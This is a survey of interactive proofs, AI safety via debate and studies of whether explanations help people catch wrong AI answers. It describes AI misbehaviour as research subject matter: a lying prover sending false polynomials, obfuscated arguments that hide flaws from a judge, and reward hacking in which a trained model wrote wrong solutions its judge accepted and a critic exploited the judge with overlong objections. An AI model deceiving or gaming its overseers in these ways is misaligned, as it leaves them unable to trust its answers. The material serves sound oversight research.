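### Interactive proofs

This procedure is an interactive proof, an idea Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. A powerful prover, here the AI, tries to convince a checker that can toss coins but has only polynomial time. An honest prover almost always convinces the checker of a true claim (completeness), and no prover, however powerful or dishonest, has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one (soundness).

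The remaining chance of error is unavoidable. Goldreich and colleagues note that if the checker must never accept a false claim, interactive proofs cover nothing beyond NP. The same is true if the checker cannot toss coins.

### Checking that a formula has no solution

The sum-check protocol is an interactive proof for the claim that a SAT formula has no solution. Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, presents a version that begins by turning the formula into a polynomial. A variable x stays x, "not x" becomes 1 − x, "or" becomes addition, and "and" becomes multiplication. For example,

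(x or y)(not x)(not y) becomes F(x, y) = (x + y)(1 − x)(1 − y).

If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, F is positive for every setting that makes the formula true and 0 for every other setting. The formula therefore has no solution exactly when the values of F for all settings add up to 0.

The checker could add up the four values here, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ values. The protocol avoids this by also evaluating F at numbers other than 0 and 1, which have no meaning as truth values. Two different polynomials of degree m or less agree at no more than m points, so a false polynomial will almost certainly give the wrong value at a random point.

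To keep the numbers small, both sides use only remainders after division by a prime q. For n variables and m clauses with at most three parts each, q must be larger than 2ⁿ × 3ᵐ, so that a positive total cannot leave a remainder of 0. Here 2ⁿ × 3ᵐ is 4 × 27 = 108, so q can be 109, which is prime.

The AI claims that the total is 0, and the protocol removes one variable per round:

| Round | The AI sends | The checker confirms | Random number | New value |
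|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P(x) = x − x², as the formula for F(x, 0) + F(x, 1) | P(0) + P(1) = 0 | x = 5 | P(5) = −20 |
| 2 | Q(y) = 4y² + 16y − 20, as the formula for F(5, y) | Q(0) + Q(1) = −20 | y = 7 | Q(7) = 288 |

The checker then calculates F(5, 7) directly from the original formula. It is 12 × (−4) × (−6) = 288, so the checker accepts. (The table shows the numbers in full. On division by 109, −20 leaves 89 and 288 leaves 70.)

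#### What happens when the AI lies

If the last clause is "y" instead of "not y", the formula has a solution, with x false and y true. The polynomial is now F(x, y) = (x + y)(1 − x)y, and its four values add up to 1.

The correct polynomial for the first round is 1 − x². Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which would expose the lie. The AI could instead send x − x², which passes the test. The two polynomials are equal only at x = 1, so any other random number leaves the AI with another false claim to defend. If the checker picks 5, the AI has to defend the claim that F(5, 0) + F(5, 1) is −20, when it is −24.

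The correct polynomial for the second round, −4y² − 20y, would expose this lie too. The AI could instead send −4y² − 16y, which passes the test because its values at 0 and 1 add up to −20. But if the checker then picks 7, this polynomial gives −308, while F(5, 7) is −336. These leave different remainders when divided by 109, so the checker rejects the claim.

In each round, a false polynomial can match the correct one at no more than m of the q possible numbers. Katz shows that the AI's chance of getting a false claim accepted is therefore at most nm/q. In this example the bound is 6/109, or about 5.5%. For 100 variables and 400 clauses, q has at least 221 digits and the bound is below 10⁻²¹⁶. The checker reads 100 polynomials with at most 401 coefficients each.

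The checker can reveal its random numbers, but must choose each one after the AI has sent that round's polynomial. If the AI could predict that the number would be 5, it could send a false polynomial with the correct value at 5. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) formalises the protocol in the proof assistant Isabelle.

A variation can confirm the exact number of solutions. The clause (a or b or c) becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c), which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The total then equals the number of solutions, so the checker can also test a claim such as "this is the only solution", for which nobody knows a short written certificate.

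### IP = PSPACE

IP is the class of yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and coNP, as well as questions that alternate "there is" with "for every", such as whether a player can force a win in a board game of limited length.

In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, a result that *State of the Art Report* (2023) describes in a survey of verified computation. The lecture notes *permanent and interactive proofs* explain that no interactive proof can go beyond PSPACE, because a program with polynomial memory can work through every possible exchange of messages.

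Swapping "yes" and "no" in a PSPACE problem gives another PSPACE problem, so both answers to every such problem have interactive proofs. The checker can therefore verify a "no" as well as a "yes".

The prover still has to do exponential work. In the first round of sum-check, an honest AI has to add up F over half of all the variable settings, or about 6 × 10²⁹ settings for 100 variables. Shortcuts exist for some formulas, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one. A short argument that the formula has no solution isn't enough, because the AI needs the exact polynomials.

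The prover's work is manageable in some practical settings. *iSMC* (2026) presents a model checker (a program that tests whether a design can ever break a stated rule) that supports its answers with interactive proofs.

### Why human judgement is different

The last step of sum-check evaluates the formula at values such as x = 5 and y = 7. A program can do this, but a person who can judge whether a contract clause is fair cannot say what the answer would be if "fair" had the value 5.

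In complexity theory, a black box or oracle is a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE is false when the computations may consult a black box, such as a human judge. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reports a severe new example of this failure: with a suitable black box, some problems that a quantum computer could solve quickly have no interactive proof.

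### Debate between two AI systems

A second AI can partly make up for the checker's inability to read the whole proof. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements for opposite answers, and that a human judge then decide which system gave the most true and useful information.

If one system claims that a maze has no way out, the other can respond by drawing a path, and the judge only has to check that path. If one system claims that White has a winning move in chess, it names the move, the other plays the best reply it can find, and they continue until the judge can see who has won, so the judge examines one line of play instead of all of them.

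Irving and colleagues showed that debate with optimal play can settle every question in PSPACE with a judge who has only polynomial time, while a judge without a debate can settle only NP questions. The theorem covers every claim of absence in PSPACE, including the claim that a large formula has no solution. But optimal play may require unlimited computing power. If the opponent is too weak to find a solution that exists, it can't refute a false claim that there is none.

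In their early experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When two systems competed to choose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

#### Checking one disputed step

Doubly-efficient debate, described in a 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, removes the need for unlimited computing power. One system writes out its whole argument or calculation. The other points to one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

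Suppose an AI uses breadth-first search to show that a 50 by 50 maze has no way out. Its record may contain 10,000 checks of neighbouring cells. If the opponent objects that the AI recorded cell (31,7) as blocked when it is open, the judge checks only that cell.

If the systems cannot share the full record, they can find the disputed step by repeatedly halving the calculation. Each time, the first AI gives the state of the calculation at the midpoint, and the opponent picks the half that contains the mistake. Twenty halvings narrow a million steps to one.

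The paper proves that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. In the basic theorem, human answers are fixed. A second version lets them vary, provided small changes in how people answer have only a small effect on the result.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because of a flaw in its method. It estimates that three quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If the opponent disputes the estimate, human raters look at the study, and the AI wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. The same method could check the claim that no study meets the review's criteria, because the opponent could refute it by naming one that does.

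The main limit is that someone with enough time must be able to check the whole written argument. The theorem therefore covers any "no" with a proof of polynomial length, such as the "no" for a maze, but not one whose shortest proof is exponentially long. The paper also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately.

#### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An AI might save more work by splitting its claim into parts and writing out only the part its opponent disputes. But a dishonest AI can split an easy question into parts that are too hard to judge, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem.

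*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a false claim of absence. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes, and an AI claims that it is prime. The AI divides the possible divisors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a divisor. The opponent can use the Miller-Rabin test to show that the number is composite, so both systems know that the argument has a flaw. But neither can tell which range is wrong, because that would require finding a divisor.

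In prover-estimator debate, the opponent gives each part of the argument a probability instead of choosing one part to attack. The first AI, called the prover, must then pick a part and say whether the opponent's probability is too high or too low.

If one of ten ranges contains the divisor and neither system knows which, the opponent can give each claim of "no divisor here" a probability of 90%. Whichever range the prover picks, the claim about it is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover splits that range into ten, the next estimate is off by about 0.01. The prover is rewarded for finding errors in the estimates, so it earns very little. A human judges only the final round, when the remaining claim is small enough to check.

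The main theorem has two parts:

- **Soundness:** An opponent with somewhat more computing power than the prover can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low, even if the prover's argument is obfuscated.
- **Completeness:** An honest prover can earn a higher reward if it can answer every part of its argument and the conclusion does not depend too delicately on any of them.

These are averages over many questions, so they do not guarantee that any particular answer is right. The theorem also covers only problems where both answers have checkable proofs, so it does not apply to claims that no solution exists when those claims lack such a proof. The main theorem in the 2025 paper contained an error, which three additional authors found and corrected in a version from July 2026.

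Claims of absence have particular difficulty meeting the requirement of stability, which is that a conclusion should not depend too delicately on its parts. If two thirds of studies favour a drug, serious flaws in a few will not change the majority. But a proof by cases that no solution exists fails if a single case is wrong. Such a proof is as unstable as possible by the paper's measure, so the theorem no longer guarantees that checking it takes less work than reading the whole argument.

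### Proofs from a single AI

Debate relies on the two systems having similar abilities and on one of them telling the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue that both conditions may fail in practice. They design interactive proofs between one AI and a checker who can consult a black box.

One of their methods works when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction ε of the black box's answers were wrong. The checker can then test a sample of the answers. The sample size grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, so a result that tolerates fewer wrong answers needs more checks.

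Claims of absence are usually fragile in this sense. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 files and reports that none contains a password. If one file does, a person who reads 100 of them at random has a 10% chance of finding it. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient single-AI method works for every computation of this kind, because the checker may have to verify every answer.

Another of their methods avoids this problem if a low-degree polynomial gives the black box's answers. Any database can be encoded as such a polynomial, and the checker then needs only one lookup in the encoded version. The method therefore covers claims such as "no record matches", if the checker has a trustworthy encoding. Unlike the sum-check guarantee, this one holds only against an AI limited to polynomial time.

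#### Training an AI to prove its answers

Developers can also train a model to act as the prover in an existing interactive proof. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum call these self-proving models. A fixed program questions the model about each answer and accepts the answer only if the model's replies pass its tests.

According to Chen and colleagues, this method keeps the usual soundness guarantee, so the checking program will rarely accept a false answer however the model behaves. Completeness holds only on average over the kinds of question used, so the model may fail to prove some correct answers. The method can cover any claim of absence, but only if the claim already has an interactive proof and the model can learn to give the replies.

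*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) extends this approach to checkers that are trained models. Such checkers can handle questions for which nobody can write a checking program, but they can make mistakes that no theorem rules out.

A related method, the prover-verifier game, trains a model to write solutions that a smaller model can judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that these games reward reasoning that is easy to follow, rather than true conclusions. A clear argument that no solution exists may still omit a case.

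### Experiments with debate

#### Human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. Each person chose between two statements, read or took part in a discussion, and chose again. About half began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

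In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words. In the comparison condition, a single copy argued for one statement, which was false in half the sessions, and the person could ask it questions. The researchers also tested AI models as judges of the debates:

| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
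| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvements for people who saw debates and for GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, as was Gemma's decline. The changes for Claude Sonnet 4 and for people with a single adviser were not significant.

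People in the debate condition started about ten points lower than those with a single adviser, so they had more room to improve. After the discussions, they were about nine points ahead but still wrong in more than 40% of cases.

More confident judgements were more often right. When people were at least 85% confident after reading a debate, they were right 75% of the time, but they were that confident in only 27.6% of judgements.

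#### Model judges

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed an answer, a copy of the stronger model acted as critic, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The critic could agree with the answer, unlike the debaters in the study by Carro and colleagues.

Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs, compared with letting the stronger model defend its answer alone, and made no difference in the other two. The score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. This may explain why the critic helped, but the evidence comes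 from only five pairs.

Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers. In the successful pairs, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. A critic can refute the claim that a program is correct by giving one input on which it fails, which the judge can then check. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement.

If the critic finds no bad input, that is only a failed search, not a proof that the program is correct.

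#### Training with a critic

A model trained with rewards from an AI judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The trained model both wrote solutions and criticised them, and earned rewards in each role for convincing the judge.

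Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. A model trained with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without it and training with the answers. More importantly, the model trained without the critic soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy declined. With the critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer.

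The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time, even though many of the solutions were correct. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limits can keep a critic from explaining a real flaw clearly.

### Do the theorems apply to ordinary questions?

The theorems require an exact claim, a rule for checking each step and a judge who applies it reliably. The question "Is there anything in this contract that could harm me?" meets none of these requirements. People may disagree about what counts as harm, and no polynomial represents the contract. A person can ask the AI twenty questions about it, but twenty good answers do not limit the chance of accepting a false claim to something like 2⁻²⁰, because nobody knows how likely it is that an AI defending a false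 claim would give the same answers.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies this situation, in which a person who makes mistakes questions a single model. The paper separates guarantees that hold against every strategy of the AI from guarantees about the average error on a set of tasks. A model with a low average error can still mislead people on the questions where they are weakest.

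One reply is to make the claim more exact. "No clause lets the landlord raise the rent before 2028" is still a universal claim, but an opponent can refute it by quoting a single clause, which a lawyer can judge on its own. Another is to ask several people about each disputed step, as Chen and colleagues suggest. This reduces random mistakes but does not help if everyone misunderstands the clause in the same way.

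*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) outlines an argument that training by debate could make an AI research agent safe to use inside a company, even though it will still make some errors. The argument would require evidence that the agent has become good at debating, that being good at debating makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that its work can tolerate occasional errors. Many small research results might meet the last condition, but a single "no" on which an irreversible decision depends would not.

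Critics also doubt that a judge can recognise a misleading argument. Debate relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute, and the evidence on this is mixed. In one experiment by Carro and colleagues, panels of three copies of the same model discussed a debate they had read. Judges who were alone in holding the correct view gave it up in 25.8% of cases, compared with 17.7% for judges who were alone in holding the wrong view. In panels of different models, lone correct judges gave up their view less often (18.7%) than lone wrong ones (25.8%), though with three judges the difference between the two kinds of panel was not statistically significant.

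In theory, prover-estimator debate answers the objection by giving no reward for an argument that nobody can assess. But it also rejects some correct arguments, so a rejected claim that no solution exists may still be true.

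## Whether explanations help people catch wrong answers

People who take advice from an AI can accept a wrong answer, which researchers call overreliance, or reject a right one, which they call underreliance. Most experiments found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, and in some they made people more likely to accept wrong answers. Many researchers had expected explanations to help, because a bad explanation should reveal that the answer is wrong.

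### Explanations that allow a check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision a person makes with an AI only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. A path through a maze lets the person check the solution, but a list of the factors that most influenced an AI's prediction about a defendant only describes how the AI reached that prediction, so it doesn't help the person verify whether the defendant will reoffend.

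A rise in accuracy doesn't by itself show that people verified anything. Suppose people working alone are right 60% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time. If people accept every answer because the explanations persuade them, their accuracy rises from 60% to 90% without anyone catching an error. If the AI were less accurate than the people, accepting every answer would lower their accuracy. Fok and Weld therefore look for complementary performance, where people working with the AI are more accurate than either alone, which in this example means more than 90%.

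Checkable answers can produce complementary performance even with a poor AI. If the AI is right with probability a, the person is right with probability h, and the person can always tell whether the AI is right, their expected accuracy together is

a + (1 − a) × h.

Two people use an AI that is right 10% of the time, and both accept every right answer and reject nearly every wrong one. The AI raises one person's accuracy from 80% to 82%, as in the earlier example, and the other's from 50% to 55%. Because their final accuracy differs so much, Fok and Weld prefer to judge a team by the accuracy of its final decisions rather than by how well the person sorts the AI's answers.

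Explanations in this field usually highlight the words or factors that most influenced the AI's answer. People tend to treat a highlight as confirmation if it fits their own view and explain it away if it doesn't. Occasionally a highlight exposes an obvious fault, such as a diagnosis of lung cancer based on a mark outside the lung. But the basis for a wrong answer often looks plausible, and an AI can also reach the right answer for the wrong reason.

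Making explanations more faithful to the AI's reasoning does not solve this problem. Some AI systems are simple enough for a person to see exactly how they work, while others need a second program to approximate their reasoning. Fok and Weld cite two studies in which this difference had no significant effect on people's decisions.

The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis showed in 1986 that a group can solve a mathematical problem if just one member has the answer and can demonstrate it. The other members need enough knowledge to recognise a correct solution, and the member who has the answer needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Nobody can demonstrate the answer to a question of taste or judgement, so the group has to rely on agreement instead.

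### Twenty-nine earlier results

Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier experiments and noted whether the explanations allowed verification and whether people achieved complementary performance:

| Explanation allows verification | Complementary performance | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5 |
| No | Unclear | 3 |
| No | No | 21 |

The five successes involved quiz questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two multiple-choice tasks with interactive explanations. The 21 failures included predicting reoffending and stock prices, and detecting fraud and fake reviews. In the three unclear cases, people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores also achieved complementary performance, so the explanations may have added nothing.

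If verification made no difference, the chance of five successes falling on exactly the five checkable tasks would be 1 in 118,755. But that figure assumes that judgments about which tasks were checkable were independent of judgments about which were successes, and Fok and Weld made both.

Some of the table's entries are open to dispute. Alicia Parrish and colleagues and Samuel Bowman and colleagues both ran experiments that gave people written arguments about multiple-choice questions. The table counts only Bowman's explanations, which were interactive, as allowing verification, and only Bowman's experiment produced complementary performance. A reader who didn't know the results might have classified the two experiments differently.

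A larger review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. According to MIT Sloan, the review covered 370 results from 106 experiments, and combinations were most promising where people outperformed the AI. The average does not test the theory about verification.

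### The maze experiments

A better test of the theory is to vary how hard an explanation is to check and see what people do. Vasconcelos and colleagues did this in five studies with 731 participants, using the small, medium and large mazes described earlier, each with four possible exits.

The researchers simulated the AI and set its accuracy at 80%. People working alone had scored 83.5% in pilot studies, so nobody could gain much by always following the AI or always ignoring it. Participants first practised with feedback, then did the main phase without feedback and without knowing how accurate the AI was. Those given small or medium mazes saw 30, and the AI gave a wrong answer on six of them. Those given large mazes saw 15.

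Vasconcelos and colleagues expected people to weigh effort against reward when choosing whether to accept the AI's exit, solve the maze alone or check the AI's path. On a small maze, checking the path saves little effort because solving the maze is already easy. On a large one, checking takes far less work than solving, so they expected more people to check.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Effect on acceptance of wrong answers |
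|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Highlighted path or no path | Lower with a path on large mazes, no clear difference on small or medium ones |
| 2 | 340, of whom 170 were new | Highlighted path or written directions | Lower with the highlighted path on medium and large mazes |
| 3 | 286, of whom 31 were new | Five kinds of explanation, including none, on large mazes | Zero when a colour change marked wall crossings |
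| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent per correct large maze | Lower with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Price people would pay for a path | Not measured |

#### Maze size

An earlier workshop paper on the first study allows a rough estimate of the size of the effect. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *When Do XAI Methods Work?*, published the coefficients of a statistical model. They imply these probabilities that a typical participant would accept a wrong answer on a typical maze:

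| Maze | No path | Highlighted path |
|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 25 by 25 | 20% | 9% |
| 50 by 50 | 67% | 27% |

Someone who ignored the AI and guessed would match its wrong answer 25% of the time. On the large mazes, people who weren't shown a path were much more likely than that to pick the AI's wrong exit.

The researchers had also predicted an effect on the medium mazes, but the apparent drop from 20% to 9% was too uncertain to confirm it. They suggest that these mazes were not hard enough, which fits their account, but they proposed this after seeing the result. They had also expected the effect on large mazes to depend on how much a person enjoys demanding thought, but found no sign of this.

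#### The form of the path

As mentioned earlier, people with written directions did no better than people with no path. So an explanation can contain everything needed to check an answer and still not help, if following it takes as much effort as doing the task.

The third study made errors easier to spot. In one version, the line stopped where it hit a wall, and in another, it continued beyond the wall in blue. None of the 15 people who saw the blue lines ever accepted a wrong answer, but with so few people, the true share who would sometimes accept one could still be as high as about 18%. The researchers also recruited this group later than the comparison groups.

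A program has to detect the wall crossing before it can colour the line blue, so it could simply reject the path. The third study therefore shows that people heed a clear warning, but not that they can find the error themselves. Stopping the line at the wall left more of the checking to the person and was not clearly better than the ordinary highlighted line.

#### Rewards and prices

In the fourth study, each participant solved some mazes for a bonus of 1 cent and others for 50 cents. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was larger. The highlighted path again reduced overreliance, which replicates the main result of the first study with new participants.

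The fifth study measured how much people valued being shown a path. Participants chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer and earning 50 for solving it with the answer and a path. The next offer for the path option was lower if they chose it and higher if they refused. After five choices, the difference between 100 and the latest offer was the price they would pay for the path.

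On medium mazes, people valued the highlighted path about 19 credits more than written directions. They also valued it 17 credits more on medium mazes than on small ones. The workshop paper's coefficients suggest that they would pay about 25 of the 100 credits for the highlighted path and only 7 for the directions. These sums are small, since 100 credits were worth 10 cents, but they show that people recognised which explanation would save them effort.

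In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos notes that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than doing the task, and suggests, "Maybe we need to build some."

### What the maze experiments did not test

The AI's path crossed a wall whenever the AI chose the wrong exit, and never when it chose the right one. A participant who saw the path cross a wall could therefore safely reject the answer. In general, a failed path is not enough to show that the answer is wrong.

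The maze experiments did not test one-sided verifiability, even though Fok and Weld use the maze task to illustrate it. A test would need some correct exits shown with paths that cross walls, and some mazes with no way out. Researchers could count how often people reject a correct exit because of its path, and how often they accept a false claim that a maze has no way out. People who had learned from the original experiment that a path through a wall means a wrong exit might do badly on such a test.

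#### Did people and AI together beat both?

Fok and Weld list the maze experiments among their five examples of complementary performance, which here requires people shown paths to be more accurate than both the AI and people working alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues report only that people were more accurate on large mazes when shown paths than when shown just the AI's answer, and they describe this finding as exploratory. Their figure of 83.5% for people working alone comes from pilot studies that mixed all three maze sizes, so it does not show how well people do alone on large mazes.

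A rough calculation makes the claim plausible. Suppose people with highlighted paths accept all the AI's right answers, so they get 80% of the mazes right, and reject 73% of its wrong ones, the rate estimated from the model for large mazes. They then reconsider 0.73 × 20 = 14.6% of the mazes. To exceed 83.5% overall, they would have to find the true exit in about a quarter of these, and guessing at random among the three remaining exits would find it in a third.

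But the calculation fails if people also rejected many right answers, and neither paper reports how often they did. The table's entry for complementary performance is a reasonable guess that the maze experiments did not establish.

#### Two abandoned studies

The researchers had first tried a different task, in which people answered questions from one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia and the AI highlighted the answer in the text. They preregistered two such studies but stopped both early because the expected effects did not seem large.

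Vasconcelos and colleagues think that five paragraphs were too easy to search. Of the people given five paragraphs without highlights, at least 7 of 17 in one study and 17 of 57 in the other wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or searched the text. Their account fits the theory, but it also means that the successful experiments used a task chosen after another had failed. Mazes may be unusually favourable because checking a path is much quicker than searching for one.

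### Two kinds of difficulty

Finding the way through a large maze takes a long time, but once someone has found it, it is clearly correct. Other decisions are hard because several answers seem plausible.

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (2024), Zhang, Buchner and colleagues studied the second kind of difficulty with 200 people. Participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or professor. An AI suggested a profession, and about half the participants also saw which words had influenced its suggestion.

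The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed without the AI. If a is the share who chose the most popular profession, the difficulty is

1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8.

This measure is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. If 84% agree, it is 0.2, which the researchers counted as easy.

Highlighted words made people less likely to accept wrong answers on easy biographies. The benefit shrank as the biographies got harder and disappeared on the hardest, where the highlights may even have done harm. In the maze experiments, explanations helped only on the hardest mazes. Fok and Weld's theory can explain both results. A highlighted path shortens the check most when the maze is large, while highlighted words help only a reader who already has a good idea of the right profession and can see that the AI relied on the wrong words.

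Even on the easy biographies, people did worse with the AI than without it, whether or not they saw highlights. However, Zhang and colleagues chose test cases in which the AI was wrong and most people in an earlier trial had disagreed with it. The comparison therefore shows that the highlights didn't fully protect people from wrong suggestions, but it doesn't show that the AI lowered their accuracy overall.

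A smaller experiment shows that people can sometimes check an AI's answer without an explanation, because they can see the right answer for themselves. In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (2024), Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues asked 34 people to identify objects in blurred images and measured their mental effort with electrodes on the scalp. On images that took little effort, people and the AI did better together than either did alone. On images that took more, people relied on the AI too much. Heat maps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI made no significant difference in either case.

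### Partial explanations

Researchers use the term cognitive forcing for methods meant to make people think harder, such as leaving something out of an AI's explanation or making people wait before they see it. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which cognitive forcing made people accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so their overall performance did not improve.

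*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations on two tasks. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path in a network whose links had different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The paper reports that people with partial explanations accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people with none, but more than people with full explanations.

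This result gives some support to Fok and Weld's suggestion that highlighting 90% of a path might be enough to help. It doesn't confirm it, because they predicted complementary performance and the result concerns overreliance. It also isn't a reason to leave out part of an explanation that people could check in full.

People caught some wrong suggestions in the shortest-path task, even though a route alone cannot prove that no shorter one exists. An explanation can therefore reduce errors without fully proving that a suggestion is correct, but people still can't be sure that the suggestions they accept are right.

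### Answers from language models

A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any answer, right or wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment that separated the effects of explanations, sources and inconsistencies. Explanations alone made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. People were less likely to accept wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

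A paragraph of reasons persuades people by making an answer look more complete, while a link to a source helps them check it. Inconsistencies can also help. A reader who notices that two sentences conflict can tell without looking anything up that at least one is false, though the final answer may still be right.

*PaperTrail* (2026) reports that checkable sources also help people accept the right answers. Marking the words a model is unsure of, or withholding its direct answer, has been less successful. These measures can reduce overreliance, but they often slow people down and don't reliably help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

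When evidence is easy to open, many people use it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues. Participants saw a claim with a model's verdict and stated certainty, and some also saw an explanation. They could open two passages of evidence for each claim. Most participants (64%) opened both passages every time, and only three never opened any.

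Participants also found the explanations useful, especially when the model was right or very certain. That does little to help people catch errors, since checks matter most when the answer is wrong. People in an experiment may also open more passages than they would in everyday use, when they have other things to do.

#### Sources and "no" answers

A source can confirm some negative answers. If someone claims that a bridge opened in 1932 and an AI says this is false, a reliable record that it opened in 1937 confirms the AI's answer. Although the answer is worded as a negative, it rests on an existential claim, that a record with a different date exists.

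No single passage can confirm the answer "no source supports this claim", because the answer covers every source. The AI could list the archives and search terms it used, which makes the search easier to repeat and may reveal an obvious gap. The list proves that no source exists only if it covers every place where one could be, for example if the claim is about a single public register and the AI searched all of it.

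#### Measuring whether a justification helps

Researchers have often tested explanations by asking whether they help people predict what a model will do when its input changes. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring instead whether a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, which is closer to the decision a user faces. For example, a user could predict that a model will always call a maze unsolvable and still not know whether a particular maze has a solution.

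A test of whether explanations help people catch wrong answers needs to include both right and wrong answers. If an explanation raises acceptance of right answers from 70% to 90% and of wrong answers from 40% to 60%, people have become more trusting but no better at telling the two apart. If the AI is usually right, people's overall accuracy would still rise, which could make the explanation look more useful than it is.

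### Objections to the theory

If verifying an answer means finding out whether it is correct, the theory can seem circular, because an explanation that allows this will obviously help people decide whether to accept the answer. Fok and Weld concede that it "may appear self-evident", but point out that most research has pursued other goals, such as faithfulness to the AI's reasoning.

That reply explains why the theory was worth stating, but it doesn't remove the circularity. The theory makes a real prediction only if researchers can tell how checkable an explanation is before they see whether it improves decisions. They could time people as they check it, or ask what people would pay for it, as in the fifth maze study. The predicted effect did not appear on medium mazes, which shows that predictions about the effort of checking can fail. Fok and Weld's conjecture about the maze with three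 exits can also be tested.

The measure of verifiability proposed in *Justified or Just Convincing?* cannot explain why a justification helped people judge answers correctly, because the measure defines a justification as verifiable if it helped them do so.

#### Tasks with no checkable answer

For many important decisions, nobody can check the answer at the time. Two loan applicants may have identical records, and one may repay while the other defaults. An explanation based on those records can't help anyone predict which one will default.

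Fok and Weld accept this as a limit on what explanations can do. They suggest judging people by whether they followed the adviser more likely to be right, not by how each case turned out. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999%, an unsure person should follow the AI, even in the rare case where it is wrong.

A person and an AI can do better together than either would alone, even if the person doesn't check the AI's answers, as long as the person knows when the AI tends to fail. For example, a camera's automatic exposure usually works but often goes wrong in snow, so an experienced photographer overrides it there without checking the camera's calculation for that picture. Explanations of how an AI works might help people learn such patterns over time, and an experiment on single decisions could miss this benefit.

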